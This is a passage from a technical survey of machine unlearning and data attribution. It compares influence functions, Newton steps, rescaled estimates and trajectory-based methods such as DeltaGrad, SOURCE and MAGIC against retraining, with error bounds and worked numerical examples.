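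‖∇f(θ̂)‖ ≤ kL/(n − k)

At the retrained parameters, ∇f is zero. If f is strongly convex with constant λ, its gradient must change by a minimum amount between the two points:

λ‖θ̂_R − θ̂‖² ≤ (∇f(θ̂_R) − ∇f(θ̂))ᵀ(θ̂_R − θ̂) ≤ ‖∇f(θ̂)‖ · ‖θ̂_R − θ̂‖

Dividing by ‖θ̂_R − θ̂‖ and inserting the limit on the gradient gives

‖θ̂_R − θ̂‖ ≤ kL/((n − k)λ)

This sensitivity covers every choice of k training points. For the 10,000 numbers, λ is 1 and the largest gradient is about 3.9, so the bound for 100 deletions is 0.039. That is about 1.5 times the true worst case of 0.027 and 39 times the typical random shift.

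The bound is much looser when λ is small. It is exact only if every deleted gradient has the maximum length, all of them point the same way, and the loss has its lowest possible curvature in that direction. This combination is unlikely in logistic regression because a point's gradient lies along its input vector x_i, and the point also adds curvature along x_i. Gradients therefore tend to lie in directions where the data make the loss curve more sharply, while λ is the curvature in the flattest direction, where often only the penalty contributes.

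Koh and colleagues chose their penalties by cross-validation, and these correspond to λ between 0.0001 and 0.022 on their six datasets. For one dataset, with 24,177 training points and λ = 0.0001, the bound on the shift is about 0.4L when one point is deleted and about 100L when 1% of the points are deleted.

### Rates for logistic regression

A more realistic analysis needs assumptions about the data. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins study logistic regression with n independent training points, whose inputs are d independent standard normal variables. They assume that the best possible parameter vector has length about 1 and that k and d are both well below √n. They prove upper and lower bounds on the errors, and these bounds agree up to powers of log n. The table gives the resulting rates without constants or logarithms.

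| | Random forget set | Worst forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the parameter shift | √(kd)/n | (√(kd) + k)/n |
| Error of the Newton step | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Gap between influence function and Newton step | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

The first row follows from the lengths of the gradients. A vector of d standard normal inputs has length about √d, and so does a typical gradient. By the √k law, k random gradients sum to a vector of length about √(kd). The summed loss has curvature of about n in every direction, so dividing the length of the gradient sum by n gives a shift of about √(kd)/n.

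Choosing the worst possible forget set increases the shift surprisingly little. Each gradient has length √d, but its component along any one direction is only about 1, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles. Choosing k points whose gradients all have positive components along the same direction therefore adds only about k to the length of the sum. This increase matters once k exceeds d. The mean has d = 1, so choosing the largest numbers had a strong effect from the start.

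The second row is the square of the first. A Newton step would reach the minimum exactly if the Hessian were constant. Over a step of length s, the Hessian of the summed loss changes by about n·s, which leaves a gradient of about n·s² at the end of the step. Dividing by the curvature n gives a remaining distance of about s². The Newton step's relative error is therefore about equal to the length of the shift, which is √(kd)/n for random sets.

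The influence function's error also comes from keeping the curvature of the deleted points. For random sets, dividing the gap in the third row by the shift gives a relative error of (k + d)/n. The k/n term arises because deleting k points removes about k/n of the curvature in every direction, and the d/n term is the average leverage.

Take n = 1,000,000, d = 400 and k = 4, again without constants. Here d is nearly half of √n = 1,000, so the example is at the edge of what the theorem covers. For a random forget set:

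- The shift has length √1,600/1,000,000 = 0.00004.
- The Newton step's error is 1,600/10¹² = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.004% of the shift.
- The gap between the two estimates is 404 × 40/10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.04% of the shift.

Deleting the worst set of four points gives almost the same values, with a shift of 0.000044. The fitted parameters are about √(d/n) = 0.02 away from the best possible ones, so the deletion moves the model by about 1/500 of its statistical error. As with the mean, this ratio is √(k/n).

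The third row compares the influence function with the Newton step instead of the retrained model. This gap still determines the influence function's error when it is much larger than the Newton step's error. For random sets, it is larger by a factor of √(d/k) + √(k/d), which is about 10 in the example. The factor is smallest, at 2, when k equals d, and grows again for larger forget sets. For the worst sets, the Newton step is clearly better only while k is well below d. Beyond that point, the gap and the Newton step's error are both about k²/n².

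Older error bounds for the Newton step are far too large in this setting. Their proofs use strong convexity to bound the length of the step, which is squared in the error, and again to convert the remaining gradient into a distance, so the bounds grow as 1/λ³. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that for a random forget set these bounds are at least of order k²d/(n²λ³). The penalty λ that gives the best test performance shrinks roughly as d/n. With λ = d/n, the expression becomes k²n/d², which grows with the size of the training set. In the example it is 100, while the parameter vector has length 1 and the true error is about 10⁻⁹.

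Their own proof requires strong convexity only in a ball around the endpoint of the Newton step. Suppose the retained loss has a gradient of length at most *c* at the endpoint and curvature of at least *a* throughout the ball. Moving straight out from the endpoint in any direction, the slope rises by at least *a* per unit of distance, so the loss can only increase beyond a distance of *c*/*a*. If the ball's radius is larger than *c*/*a*, the loss must therefore have a minimum within *c*/*a* of the endpoint. This avoids a circularity in some earlier proofs, which assumed enough curvature around the retrained parameters or on the way to them, even though their location is unknown before retraining.

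### A second rescaling

The two parts of the influence function's relative error need separate corrections. Rescaled influence functions, which sum the single-point Newton steps, remove the d/n part by correcting for leverage. They do not account for the curvature that the k deletions remove together. To correct for this, Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k) and call the result the doubly rescaled influence function.

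The mean shows what each correction does. Every number has leverage 1/n. If S is the sum of m − x_i over the deleted numbers, the exact shift is S/(n − k). Deleting 1,000 of the 10,000 numbers gives these estimates:

| Estimate | Formula | Share of the exact shift |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | S/n | 90% |
| Rescaled | S/(n − 1) | 90.01% |
| Doubly rescaled | S/(n − 1) × n/(n − k) | 100.01% |
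| Newton step | S/(n − k) | 100% |

For random forget sets, the doubly rescaled estimate is within about kd/n² of the Newton step, which is no more than the Newton step's own error. For the worst forget sets, both rescaled estimates are within (k² + kd)/n² of the Newton step, so the second correction matters mainly for large random deletions. The estimate still takes little compute with this correction, because the extra factor depends only on the size of the forget set.

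Rubinstein and Hopkins tested all four estimates by deleting random points and retraining. One test used synthetic data that matched their assumptions about the inputs, with n = 65,536 and d = 512. The other used the IMDB film reviews again, with inputs from the pretrained language model BERT. In both, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were much closer to the retrained model than the other two estimates, especially for large forget sets. In the synthetic test, d is twice √n, so the ordering held outside the theorem's range. They deleted only random points, so these tests provide no evidence about the worst-case rates.

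The second rescaling helps little with duplicates. For the two copies of (4, 8) in the earlier six-point example, it changes the estimate from −0.18 to −0.27, but the exact shift is −0.89.

Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the rates for random sets to hold even when k and d are a fixed fraction of n, but they have not proved it. For worst-case sets, they expect an additional Newton-step error of k²d^(3/2)/n³. A single retained point with a long input vector can make the curvature change quickly along that vector, and an adversary could choose deletions that push the model in that direction. This term exceeds k²/n² only when d is above n^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million training points.

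### Large groups and small chosen sets in real data

The formula (k + d)/n helps explain why influence functions ranked the large groups of points tested by Koh and colleagues well but underestimated their effects. Deleting a quarter of the points at random removes about a quarter of the curvature, so the influence function gives only about three quarters of the Newton step even when leverage is negligible. This factor is similar for groups of similar size, so their ranking is preserved.

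The ranking can still fail. Koh and colleagues constructed synthetic data in which the influence function and the Newton step predicted changes of opposite sign for some groups. They also derived a formula for deleting k copies of one point. If each copy has leverage h, then for the change in a test prediction

Newton step = influence function / (1 − kh)

In the six-point example, h is 0.444 and k is 2, so the influence function's estimate is too small by a factor of 9. This factor grows with the number of copies and differs between points, so a group with a small predicted effect can have a large actual effect.

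Two of their datasets contain natural groups. The first consists of texts about chemicals and diseases, which automatic rules labelled according to whether the chemical causes the disease. Each rule gives only one of the two labels, so deleting all the examples it labelled changes the balance between the labels. Rules that labelled more examples had more influence on test performance, as one would expect from aligned gradients. The second dataset consists of 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, and the number of pairs a worker contributed did not predict that worker's influence. For both datasets, the influence function ranked the groups' effects on test loss well, with a rank correlation of 1 for the rules and between 0.77 and 0.86 for the crowdworkers.

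Very small forget sets can matter too if someone chooses them deliberately. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) asked how few data points they could drop to overturn the conclusion of a published regression. They used influence functions to rank the points by their effect on a chosen coefficient, dropped the most influential ones and refitted the model. The refit is exact, so any reversal they found this way is real even if the influence estimates were rough. In several economic studies, dropping less than 1% of the sample changed the sign of the estimated effect, while other studies were robust.

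Such reversals can occur even when standard errors are small. For normally distributed numbers, deleting the largest 1% lowers the mean by 0.027 standard deviations of the data, whatever the sample size. The standard error falls as 1/√n, so the same shift equals 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 numbers and 27 with a million. An estimated effect that is small compared with the spread of individual outcomes can therefore be highly significant and still depend on 1% of the data. For unlearning, this means that measurements on random forget sets can greatly underestimate a model's sensitivity to the removal of a deliberately chosen set, at least in models with few parameters.

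### When there are as many parameters as training points

Most theory of unlearning assumes that the number of parameters, d, is far smaller than the number of training points, n. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) explain why the usual assumptions fail when d is comparable to n. Many proofs require the curvature of each point's loss to lie between two fixed positive limits in every direction. In linear regression with a fixed penalty on the summed loss, the squared error on a single point has curvature only along that point's feature vector, x_i. In directions orthogonal to x_i, the curvature of the point's loss comes entirely from its share of the penalty, which shrinks as 1/n.

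Setting d equal to n in the rates for random sets gives a rough picture of this regime. The influence function's relative error, (k + d)/n, becomes about 1, so the error is about as large as the shift even for a single deletion. The Newton step's relative error becomes √(k/n), which is small when k is much smaller than n.

Direct analysis supports the first of these predictions. In *Newfluence*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) study a class of penalised models with normally distributed inputs. They prove that the influence function's estimate of how much deleting point i changes a test loss is 1 − h_i times the true change, apart from a much smaller error. The leverage h_i does not shrink as n grows if d grows in proportion. Newfluence divides the estimated parameter shift by 1 − h_i, as the single-point Newton step does, and then evaluates the test loss at the new parameters.

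The simulations used logistic regression with twice as many parameters as training points. With a weak penalty, the average leverage was about 0.69, so the influence function captured only around 31% of a typical point's effect. Its ranking of the training points had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking, so about 94% of pairs were in the right order. Newfluence's correlation was between 0.99 and 1.00. A strong penalty reduced the average leverage to about 0.05, and both methods then ranked the points almost perfectly. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to the influence function's accuracy, which also depends on the strength of the penalty.

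With few parameters and a large sample, the shift from deleting one point depends only on that point and the distribution of the data. When d is comparable to n, it also depends on all the other training points, as Cui (2026) explains in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*. Cui nevertheless derives a formula for the distribution of n‖θ̂_R − θ̂‖² over all single deletions, for convex losses with a penalty and normally distributed inputs. This quantity does not grow or shrink with n, so a single deletion moves the parameters by about 1/√n, which agrees with √(kd)/n for k = 1 and d = n.

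In a simulation with 4,000 parameters and 8,000 points, the shifts matched Cui's formula closely. Most points had low or moderate influence, and the number of points fell quickly as influence increased. For squared loss, the formula implies that shift lengths are distributed like the absolute values of a normal variable, so about 1% of points move the model more than 2.6 times as far as the root-mean-square shift. The scale of the distribution is proportional to the test error, so deleting a point tends to change an accurate model less than an inaccurate one. These results depend on well-behaved inputs, and real data may contain far more extreme points.

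For penalties that set some parameters exactly to zero, such as the lasso, the usual approximation assumes that the same parameters stay at zero after the deletion. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that deleting one point switches at most about √n groups of parameters between zero and nonzero, up to logarithmic factors. The assumption is therefore often false, but using it changes the leave-one-out estimate of the prediction error by only about 1/√n, again up to logarithmic factors.

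The remaining question is how many Newton steps an unlearning procedure needs. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between the retrained model and the result of one or two steps, for logistic regression with d proportional to n. In their plots, the error appears to be about k/√n after one step and k²/n^(3/2) after two, while the upper bounds they prove are larger, at k^(3/2)/√n and k³/n. The measured rates agree with Rubinstein and Hopkins's formula, kd/n², which gives k/n when d = n. A second Newton step squares this to k²/n². Zou and colleagues scale the inputs down by about √n, which makes the parameters and their errors about √n times larger, giving k/√n and k²/n^(3/2).

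An error of 1/√n after deleting one point looks harmless when the parameter vector itself has a length of about √n. But the random noise that hides this error from anyone inspecting the model must be so large that it spoils the predictions. Zou and colleagues therefore conclude that one Newton step is not enough even for a single deletion, while two are. For larger forget sets, their theorem requires the number of steps to exceed

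1 + log₂((1 + α)/(1 − 3α)), where α = log(k + 1)/log n

If we ignore constants, two steps are enough for up to 6 deletions from a million training points, while 10 deletions need three steps and 50 need five. The theorem does not apply once the number of deletions, k, approaches n^(1/3), which is 100 for n = 1,000,000.

Pandey and colleagues later showed that the need for a second step comes from the type of noise and the definition of privacy. With normally distributed noise and a definition suited to it, one step is enough as long as k is well below n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million points. The Newton step's accuracy is the same in both analyses.

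Deletion requests usually arrive one after another, so errors could also build up over time. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) study an operator who deletes a fixed share of the training data one point at a time, starting each update from the previous result. One to three Newton steps per deletion keep the error under control throughout. The number of steps depends on whether the operator may keep a copy of the model without noise, and whether the privacy guarantee covers each published model separately or the whole sequence. Each step moves the model toward the minimum of the loss on the remaining data, which also corrects most of the error left by earlier updates, so the error does not accumulate.

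These rates all assume a convex loss with a single minimum. For other losses, Rubinstein and Hopkins's general theorem guarantees that, if their local conditions hold, the loss on the retained points has a minimum near the endpoint of the Newton step. It does not guarantee that retraining would reach that minimum.

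## Tracking a deletion through stochastic gradient descent

Influence functions and Newton steps assume that training ended at a minimum of the loss. Neural network training rarely reaches one, because it usually stops after a fixed number of passes through the data or when accuracy on new examples stops improving. The parameter shift from deleting a point then depends on where training started, how large its steps were and the order in which it used the data.

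Most networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In its simplest form, each step takes one training point i and moves the parameters against that point's gradient:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

The learning rate η sets the step size, and an epoch is one pass through the training set. When SGD estimates the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 with η = 0.1, each step moves θ a tenth of the way towards the current number. The table shows θ after one epoch from θ = 0, with and without the 30, and the shift each formula predicts from the gradient and Hessian at the end of the original run.

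| Position of the 30 | θ with the 30 | θ without it | Actual shift | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 4.63 | 1.81 | −2.82 | −5.07 | −6.34 |
| First | 3.78 | 1.81 | −1.97 | −5.24 | −6.56 |

Both formulas predict far too large a shift. They also predict a slightly larger shift when the 30 comes first, but the actual shift is smaller in that case. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, point out that influence functions cannot represent when during training a point was used. This matters for models that learn first from one dataset and then from another, because the final parameters may no longer be optimal for the first dataset.

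### Two coupled runs

The table compares two coupled runs, which start from the same parameters and use the data in the same order, except that the second skips the deleted point. Coupling requires removing the point from the original sequence of steps, because using the same random seed with the shorter dataset would usually produce a different order.

Let θ_t be the parameters of the original run after t steps, θ′_t those of the run without point i, and Δ_t = θ′_t − θ_t the gap between them. The gap is zero until the original run first uses point i. At that step only the original run moves, so

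Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

The length of the gap therefore grows by at most the learning rate times the length of the gradient. At every other step, both runs use the same point j but start from different parameters:

Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t − η(∇ℓ_j(θ′_t) − ∇ℓ_j(θ_t)) = (I − ηC_t)Δ_t

Here C_t is the average Hessian of ℓ_j along the line between the two positions. If the gap lies in a direction where C_t has curvature c, the step multiplies it by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1, this gives:

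| Curvature c | Factor per step | Share of the gap left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | 270% |

Positive curvature shrinks the gap as long as ηc is below 2, zero curvature leaves it unchanged, and negative curvature widens it. In the example, the loss on every number has curvature 1. When the 30 comes first, it opens a gap of −3, which the other four steps shrink to −3 × 0.9⁴ = −1.97. When it comes last, no steps remain to shrink the gap it opens.

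Neural networks usually average the gradient over a batch of B points at each step. If b of them belong to the forget set, the second run averages over the remaining B − b. Huang, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning with Minimal Gradient Dependence for High Unlearning Ratios*, derive the recursion for this case. After some rearrangement, the amount that such a step adds to the gap is approximately

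η(b/B)(ḡ_F − ḡ_R)

where ḡ_F and ḡ_R are the mean gradients of the deleted and retained points in the batch. A deleted point whose gradient resembles those of the rest of its batch therefore adds almost nothing.

If the loss is strongly convex and the learning rate is small enough, every step shrinks the existing gap, so the effects of early steps fade. Huang and colleagues conclude that an unlearning procedure needs records of only the last few steps. But the fading can be very slow. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, a gap in the flattest direction takes about 69,000 steps to halve, so a short record would miss most of the gap.

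### Bounds on the gap

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses the gap recursion to bound how much one training point can affect a model, in order to explain why trained models also work on new data. It replaces a point instead of deleting it, so both runs move at the step that uses that point, and the gap can grow by twice as much as it can under deletion. The bounds below adapt this argument to deletion. L is now an upper limit on the length of any point's gradient anywhere along the path, and β is an upper limit on the curvature.

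For convex losses the curvature is never negative, so no step stretches the gap if the learning rate is at most 2/β. If each step picks a point at random, it picks the deleted one with probability 1/n. After T steps with learning rates η_t, the expected length of the gap is therefore at most

(L/n)(η_1 + η_2 + … + η_T)

With a constant learning rate η, the bound equals ηL times the number of epochs, so it grows for as long as training continues. For η = 0.01 and 20 epochs, it is 0.2L, regardless of the size of the dataset.

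Strong convexity removes this growth. Suppose every point's loss has curvature of at least λ and the learning rate is at most 1/β. Each step then adds at most ηL/n to the expected gap and removes at least ηλ(1 − 1/n) times its current length. The two balance at

L/((n − 1)λ)

so the expected gap never exceeds this value, no matter how long training lasts. It is the same as the sensitivity of the exact minimum to one deletion. A strongly convex loss has arbitrarily steep gradients far from its minimum, so Hardt and colleagues keep L finite by moving the parameters back into a fixed ball after any step that leaves it.

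Non-convex losses can stretch the gap by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ at every step. With η = 0.01 and β = 10, the factor is 1.1, which compounds to about 13,800 over 100 steps. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a useful bound in some cases by letting the learning rate fall as c/t. They also use the fact that SGD rarely meets the point at once. The chance that it does so within the first t_0 steps is at most t_0/n, and by the time a gap opens, the learning rate has usually fallen. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected change in the loss on any example is then at most about

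T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1))/n

For 50,000 training points and 10 epochs, the bound is 0.014 if βc = 1, ignoring constants. If βc = 9, it is 2.7, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The bound also limits only an average over data orders, so it does not cover an individual run in which the deleted point came first. If every step uses the whole training set, the deleted point affects training from the first step, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable bound for that case.

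The measured gaps were much smaller than these bounds allow. The experiments compared pairs of image and language networks trained from the same random seed, with one random training example replaced in the second run, and measured the distance between their parameters every 100 steps. The distance grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. In AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, replacing an example at the beginning of each epoch produced a considerably larger gap than replacing one at the end. For the mean, replacing an earlier example produced a smaller gap, because each later step shrank it.

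### Expanding the path around its starting point

In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues looked for a way to undo a deletion, and to predict the resulting verification error, without retraining. They approximated every gradient along the path by a Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ_0. Let g_s and H_s be the gradient and Hessian at θ_0 of the batch in step s. After t steps,

θ_t ≈ θ_0 − η Σ_s g_s + η² Σ_s H_s (g_0 + … + g_{s−1}) + …

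The first sum does not depend on the order of the data, and the deleted point contributes to it once per epoch. Their method, single-gradient unlearning, adds this contribution back to the final parameters. For a model trained for m epochs with batch size B, the update is

(ηm/B)∇ℓ_i(θ_0)

This method requires computing one gradient. Amnesiac unlearning, an earlier method, instead keeps a log of the actual updates and adds back those that involved the deleted point.

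After two epochs on the five numbers, with the 30 last in each, deleting the 30 actually shifts θ by −4.36. Single-gradient unlearning shifts it by −6.00 and amnesiac unlearning by −5.33. Both overshoot because neither accounts for how later steps shrank the effect of the first use of the 30. Single-gradient unlearning also evaluates both gradients at θ = 0, where the gradient for the 30 is largest.

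The second sum contains these interactions between steps. Computing all of its terms that involve the deleted point would take at least 1/B of the cost of training, so Thudi and colleagues leave them in the model and estimate the size of the whole sum instead. They call the estimate the unlearning error:

e = η² · (‖θ_t − θ_0‖/t) · σ · (t² − t)/2

where σ is the largest absolute curvature of a batch's loss, averaged over the steps. The derivation replaces the sum of the first s gradients by a share s/t of the total movement θ_t − θ_0. Since that movement is η times a sum of gradients, the formula should contain η instead of η². At a fixed learning rate, this changes only the scale of e. A more important limitation is that nothing in the formula refers to the forget set. It can compare ways of training a model but not the records that someone might want to delete.

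To test deleting a batch, Thudi and colleagues trained a network to a checkpoint, continued for t steps, and compared the result with a coupled run that left out the first batch after the checkpoint. To unlearn the batch, they added back its gradient, computed at the final parameters, although their derivation uses the initial ones. The examples in the batch also appeared in other epochs, before or after the omitted step, so the "retrained" model had still learned from them. The experiment therefore measured the effect of omitting one update.

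For ResNet-18, an image network, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the correlation between unlearning error and verification error was 0.934 over the first five epochs and 0.967 over five epochs that followed a longer initial training of 80 epochs. Both errors grow as training continues, so a high correlation within one run is weak evidence. A more informative comparison, across 160 training setups, found correlations of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on the related CIFAR-100.

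They also designed a regulariser to make unlearning easier. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the network's outputs to the loss on each example, which keeps the parameters closer to their starting values. They tested it on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews. The two errors had a correlation of 0.998 across the regulariser strengths they tried.

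| DistilBERT on IMDB | Unlearning error | Verification error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 85.10 | 4.35 | 92.13% |
| Moderate | 31.98 | 1.57 | 92.71% |
| Strong | 8.91 | 0.57 | 92.09% |
| Stronger still | 5.60 | 0.43 | 87.22% |

The verification error thus fell by 87% with almost no loss of accuracy. A model that stays near its starting point will probably also have a smaller parameter shift, so some of this fall might have occurred without any unlearning. Image networks lost more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the strongest regulariser reduced ResNet-18's unlearning error from 132 to 11.5 but also lowered its accuracy from 77% to 35%.

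Thudi and colleagues also compared verification error with a membership inference score, which estimates how likely a point is to have been in the training data. With amnesiac unlearning, the correlation between the two was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. A low score after unlearning therefore did not indicate that the parameters were close to those of the retrained model.

These results date from 2021 and come from a simplified form of training. The experiments used a constant learning rate and left out momentum and data augmentation to match the theory. The same code reaches 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its usual features. An expansion around θ_0 also becomes less accurate as the parameters move away from θ_0. Other methods avoid this by using the parameters that training passed through.

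### Replaying the path with DeltaGrad

DeltaGrad, which Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020) introduced, approximates the coupled run without recomputing most of its gradients. During the original training, it stores the parameters θ_t and the average gradient ∇L(θ_t) at every step. After a deletion, it starts again from θ_0. Each step requires the sum of the retained points' gradients at the new parameters θ′_t, which equals

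n∇L(θ′_t) − Σ_F ∇ℓ_i(θ′_t)

The second term takes little compute when the forget set is small. For the first, DeltaGrad corrects the stored gradient for the gap between the runs:

∇L(θ′_t) ≈ ∇L(θ_t) + B_t(θ′_t − θ_t)

Here B_t is an approximate Hessian. DeltaGrad builds it with the standard L-BFGS method from a few earlier steps where it computed both gradients exactly. It also computes the exact gradient during an initial period and at regular intervals afterwards, to stop errors from building up.

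If every tenth step is computed exactly and the initial period is short, the replay is up to about ten times faster than retraining. Wu and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 6.5 times with negligible loss of accuracy on medium-sized problems, including two-layer neural networks. Storage is the main obstacle for larger problems. At four bytes per number, a model with a million parameters trained for 10,000 steps requires 80 gigabytes, and one with a billion parameters would require 80 terabytes. Huang and colleagues note that the stored gradients also still contain information about the deleted data.

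For strongly convex losses, Wu and colleagues prove that the verification error shrinks faster than k/n as the deleted fraction k/n goes to zero. Leaving the model unchanged gives an error of order k/n, so DeltaGrad's advantage grows as deletions get smaller. The theorem requires k/n to stay below a small constant and does not give the rate at which the error grows with k/n. It therefore offers no guarantee for deleting, say, a fifth of the data, or for any neural network.

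### Differentiating the path

Another approach is to ask how the final parameters would respond to a slight reduction in a point's weight, as influence functions do, but to take the derivative through every step of training. This is unrolled differentiation. Extrapolating the derivative to complete removal gives the estimate

θ′_T − θ_T ≈ Σ_s (η/B) J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{s+1} ∇ℓ_i(θ_s)

The sum runs over the steps s that used point i, and J_r = I − ηH_r, where H_r is the Hessian of the batch in step r at θ_r. Each term is the effect of using the point once, multiplied by the J_r of every later step, which shrink or stretch it. The estimate differs from the exact gap recursion because it evaluates all Hessians at the original run's parameters and includes the deleted point's own curvature. For the two epochs on the five numbers, it gives −4.18, close to the actual shift of −4.36.

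The full calculation requires the parameters at every step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model to which anyone had applied it exactly by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the path into a few segments and treats the Hessian and the point's gradient as constant within each. If a segment has K steps, the effect of a deletion in a direction with curvature c is proportional to

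(1 − e^(−ηKc))/c

where the influence function has 1/c. For ηK = 10, the two compare as follows:

| Curvature c | Influence function, 1/c | SOURCE with one segment | Damped influence function, 1/(c + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0 | Undefined | 10 | 10 |

The formulas agree in steep directions, where training has had time to reach the minimum. The influence function predicts far too large a shift in flat directions, where the parameters have barely begun to move. The last column shows that damping with μ = 1/(ηK) has nearly the same effect. This gives a reason for damping besides numerical stability, and a value for μ that would otherwise have to be chosen by hand. When there are several segments, each later one multiplies the effect of earlier ones by e^(−ηKc), so the method can handle training in stages.

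Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six saved checkpoints and an EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian, which took six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximation. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, which involves retraining a model on many random subsets of the data and taking the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. On networks with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE scored higher than influence functions when both used a single training run. After only three epochs of training on partly corrupted data, SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that uses no Hessian. All methods scored much lower when predicting the effect of removing a single point.

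### Exact derivatives with MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data. It starts from one output of the trained model, such as its loss on a test example, and works backwards through the training steps. At each step it carries back the derivative of that output with respect to the current parameters and records how the output depends on the weight of each point in the batch. This gives one number per training point, and summing these numbers over a forget set predicts how deleting the set would change the output.

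An algorithm called REPLAY avoids storing the whole path by keeping only about log T saved states at a time. The calculation takes about T + T log T training steps in total. In practice, the calculation for one test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, it took 15 minutes on one GPU. Each further test example takes the same amount of compute again.

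Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random sets of 1% of CIFAR-10 and retraining with the same initial parameters and data order. Its predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also correctly predicted the size of the changes in loss. Its accuracy declined as they deleted more of the data, up to 20%, because a derivative is accurate only for small changes in the weights.

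MAGIC predicts outputs. Using it to find the parameter shift would take a separate backward calculation for each parameter. The shift from deleting a single forget set could also be estimated by following the gap forwards through training, but that takes at least as much compute as the coupled run, which gives the exact answer. MAGIC is therefore more useful for comparing many possible deletions by their effect on a few outputs than for carrying out one of them.

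The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights given to the data changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom could often fix this by starting the calculation a few hundred steps into training. The result then leaves out the effect of the data used before that point.

### Where the derivative fails

A derivative through training is reliable only if it is derived for the optimiser used. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step by running averages of its past gradients. Deleting a point changes these averages as well as the parameters, and both changes affect later steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a formula derived for plain SGD with one derived for AdamW. To test each formula, they left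 a point out of one update, completed the otherwise identical run and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
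| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the AdamW formula's predictions were still poor at higher learning rates. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the derivative itself. Each step adds a small error, which is larger at higher learning rates, and these errors accumulate until the end of training. Predictions were therefore better for points used late in training than for those used early.

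Over a complete training run, the derivative can become useless. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step back through training. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.45% compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁹, while the usual 32-bit format holds numbers only up to about 10³⁸. As a result, 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the size of the derivative made all the scores finite, but the datamodeling scores for two runs were only 0.22 and 0.17, close to chance.

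Short stretches of training gave much better results. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues computed the derivative over four windows of 100 steps at different stages of training, then retrained from the start of each window without some of the data. Median scores were between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, extending the window to 400 steps reduced the score to −0.08, although the batch size also changed.

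Even the accurate scores applied only to the run they came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of −0.01 to 0.09 with the old one. A coupled run shows what a deletion would have done to one model. Retraining from scratch normally changes the random choices too, and those changes can move the parameters much further than the deletion does.

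## Separating the effect of a deletion from the randomness of neural network training

When an operator retrains a network from a new random seed, part of the distance between the old and new parameters may not reflect a difference in behaviour, because many different parameter vectors define the same function.

### One network, many parameter vectors

Take a network with one input x and two hidden units. The first unit has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2, and the second has incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 5. If each unit applies a nonlinear function φ, the output is

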